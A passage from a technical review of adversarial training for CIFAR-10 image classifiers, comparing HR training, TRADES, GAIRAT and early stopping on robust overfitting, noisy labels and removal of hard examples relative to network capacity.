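The constant doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is unusual and useful for large networks, but it does depend on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at r = 8/255 it takes more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ balls to cover every possible image. Unless real images occupy a vastly smaller space, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything with 50,000 training images. In the experiments, though, the training loss usually exceeded the test loss under attack, which was not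 true of the other methods compared.

Bennouna and colleagues also offer a theory of robust overfitting. Under a condition that holds for convex losses but not generally for neural networks, they split the gap between training and test loss into two parts. The first is the gap ERM would have on the attacked data. The second, which is never negative, arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model and so a different attack. This explains why adversarial training can have a large gap, but not why robust accuracy peaks and then declines.

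To measure the decline, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues with ε = 0, so only the KL step was new.

| Method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.2 | 46.1 |
| TRADES | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| HR training | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 53.3 | 53.1 |

HR training removed most of the drop and added less than 6% to the training time, but early stopping still gave a better network. The KL step takes weight away from examples with small losses, so the result fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that those examples sustain robust overfitting. However, the only attack was 10-step PGD. After what happened to GAIRAT, that isn't enough to show that a method that stresses high-loss examples is robust.

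A more surprising result came from training on a quarter of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped and no attack. The version with only ε switched on should give wrong labels more weight, yet its error rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.8% for ERM. One possible reason is that ERM trained for 300 epochs, long enough to memorize flipped labels, and the shifting weight on the worst example in each batch may have interfered with memorization. The comparison included neither trimming nor an early-stopped ERM, so it doesn't show that pessimism is the better response to wrong labels.

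With flipped labels, the smaller sample and an attack combined, full HR training had an error rate of 36.6% and adversarial training had one of 40.6%. The attack was weak, and validation was used to choose among 64 settings for HR training but only four for adversarial training.

### Matching the policy to the labels and the network

Stressing hard examples makes sense only if their labels are reliable and the network can learn them. Even then, equal weights with early stopping are the safer default, because neither MART nor GAIRAT beat its equal-weight counterpart under AutoAttack in the tests by Dong, Liu and Shang. If many labels are wrong, GAIRAT's rule is especially risky, and it makes more sense to discount suspect examples or correct their labels.

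Whether to discount hard examples can depend on the network's capacity, even for the same data. When Dong, Liu and Shang removed the lowest-ranked 20% of CIFAR-10, or 10,000 images, small networks became more robust. The gain shrank as the networks grew deeper, and for WRN-34-10 it became a loss. More recent counts by Lee and Chung suggest why. With plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 consistently failed to learn 8,360 training images, while WRN-34-10 failed on only 2,608. Removing 10,000 images is therefore about right for the smaller network but discards thousands that the larger one can use. This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different perturbation budgets. It therefore makes sense to choose which images to remove using the network that will be trained on the rest. Softening the targets of unlearnable images is less drastic because it keeps them in the training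 set.

The direction of the effect on rare classes is easier to predict than its size, because CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class. Rare examples are often learned late, so a stability ranking would place many of them near the bottom. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training already tends to leave rare images unfitted, and deleting them would make that permanent. GAIRAT would instead give rare examples much more weight, but it would stress mislabeled examples equally.

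Removing the same share of images from every class would keep a rare class from disappearing. Dong, Liu and Shang did this when they split CIFAR-10 into a more stable and a less stable half. But equal removal wouldn't protect an unusual kind of image within a class, such as a cat photographed from behind. Checking those images by hand may be the only way to separate them from the mistakes.
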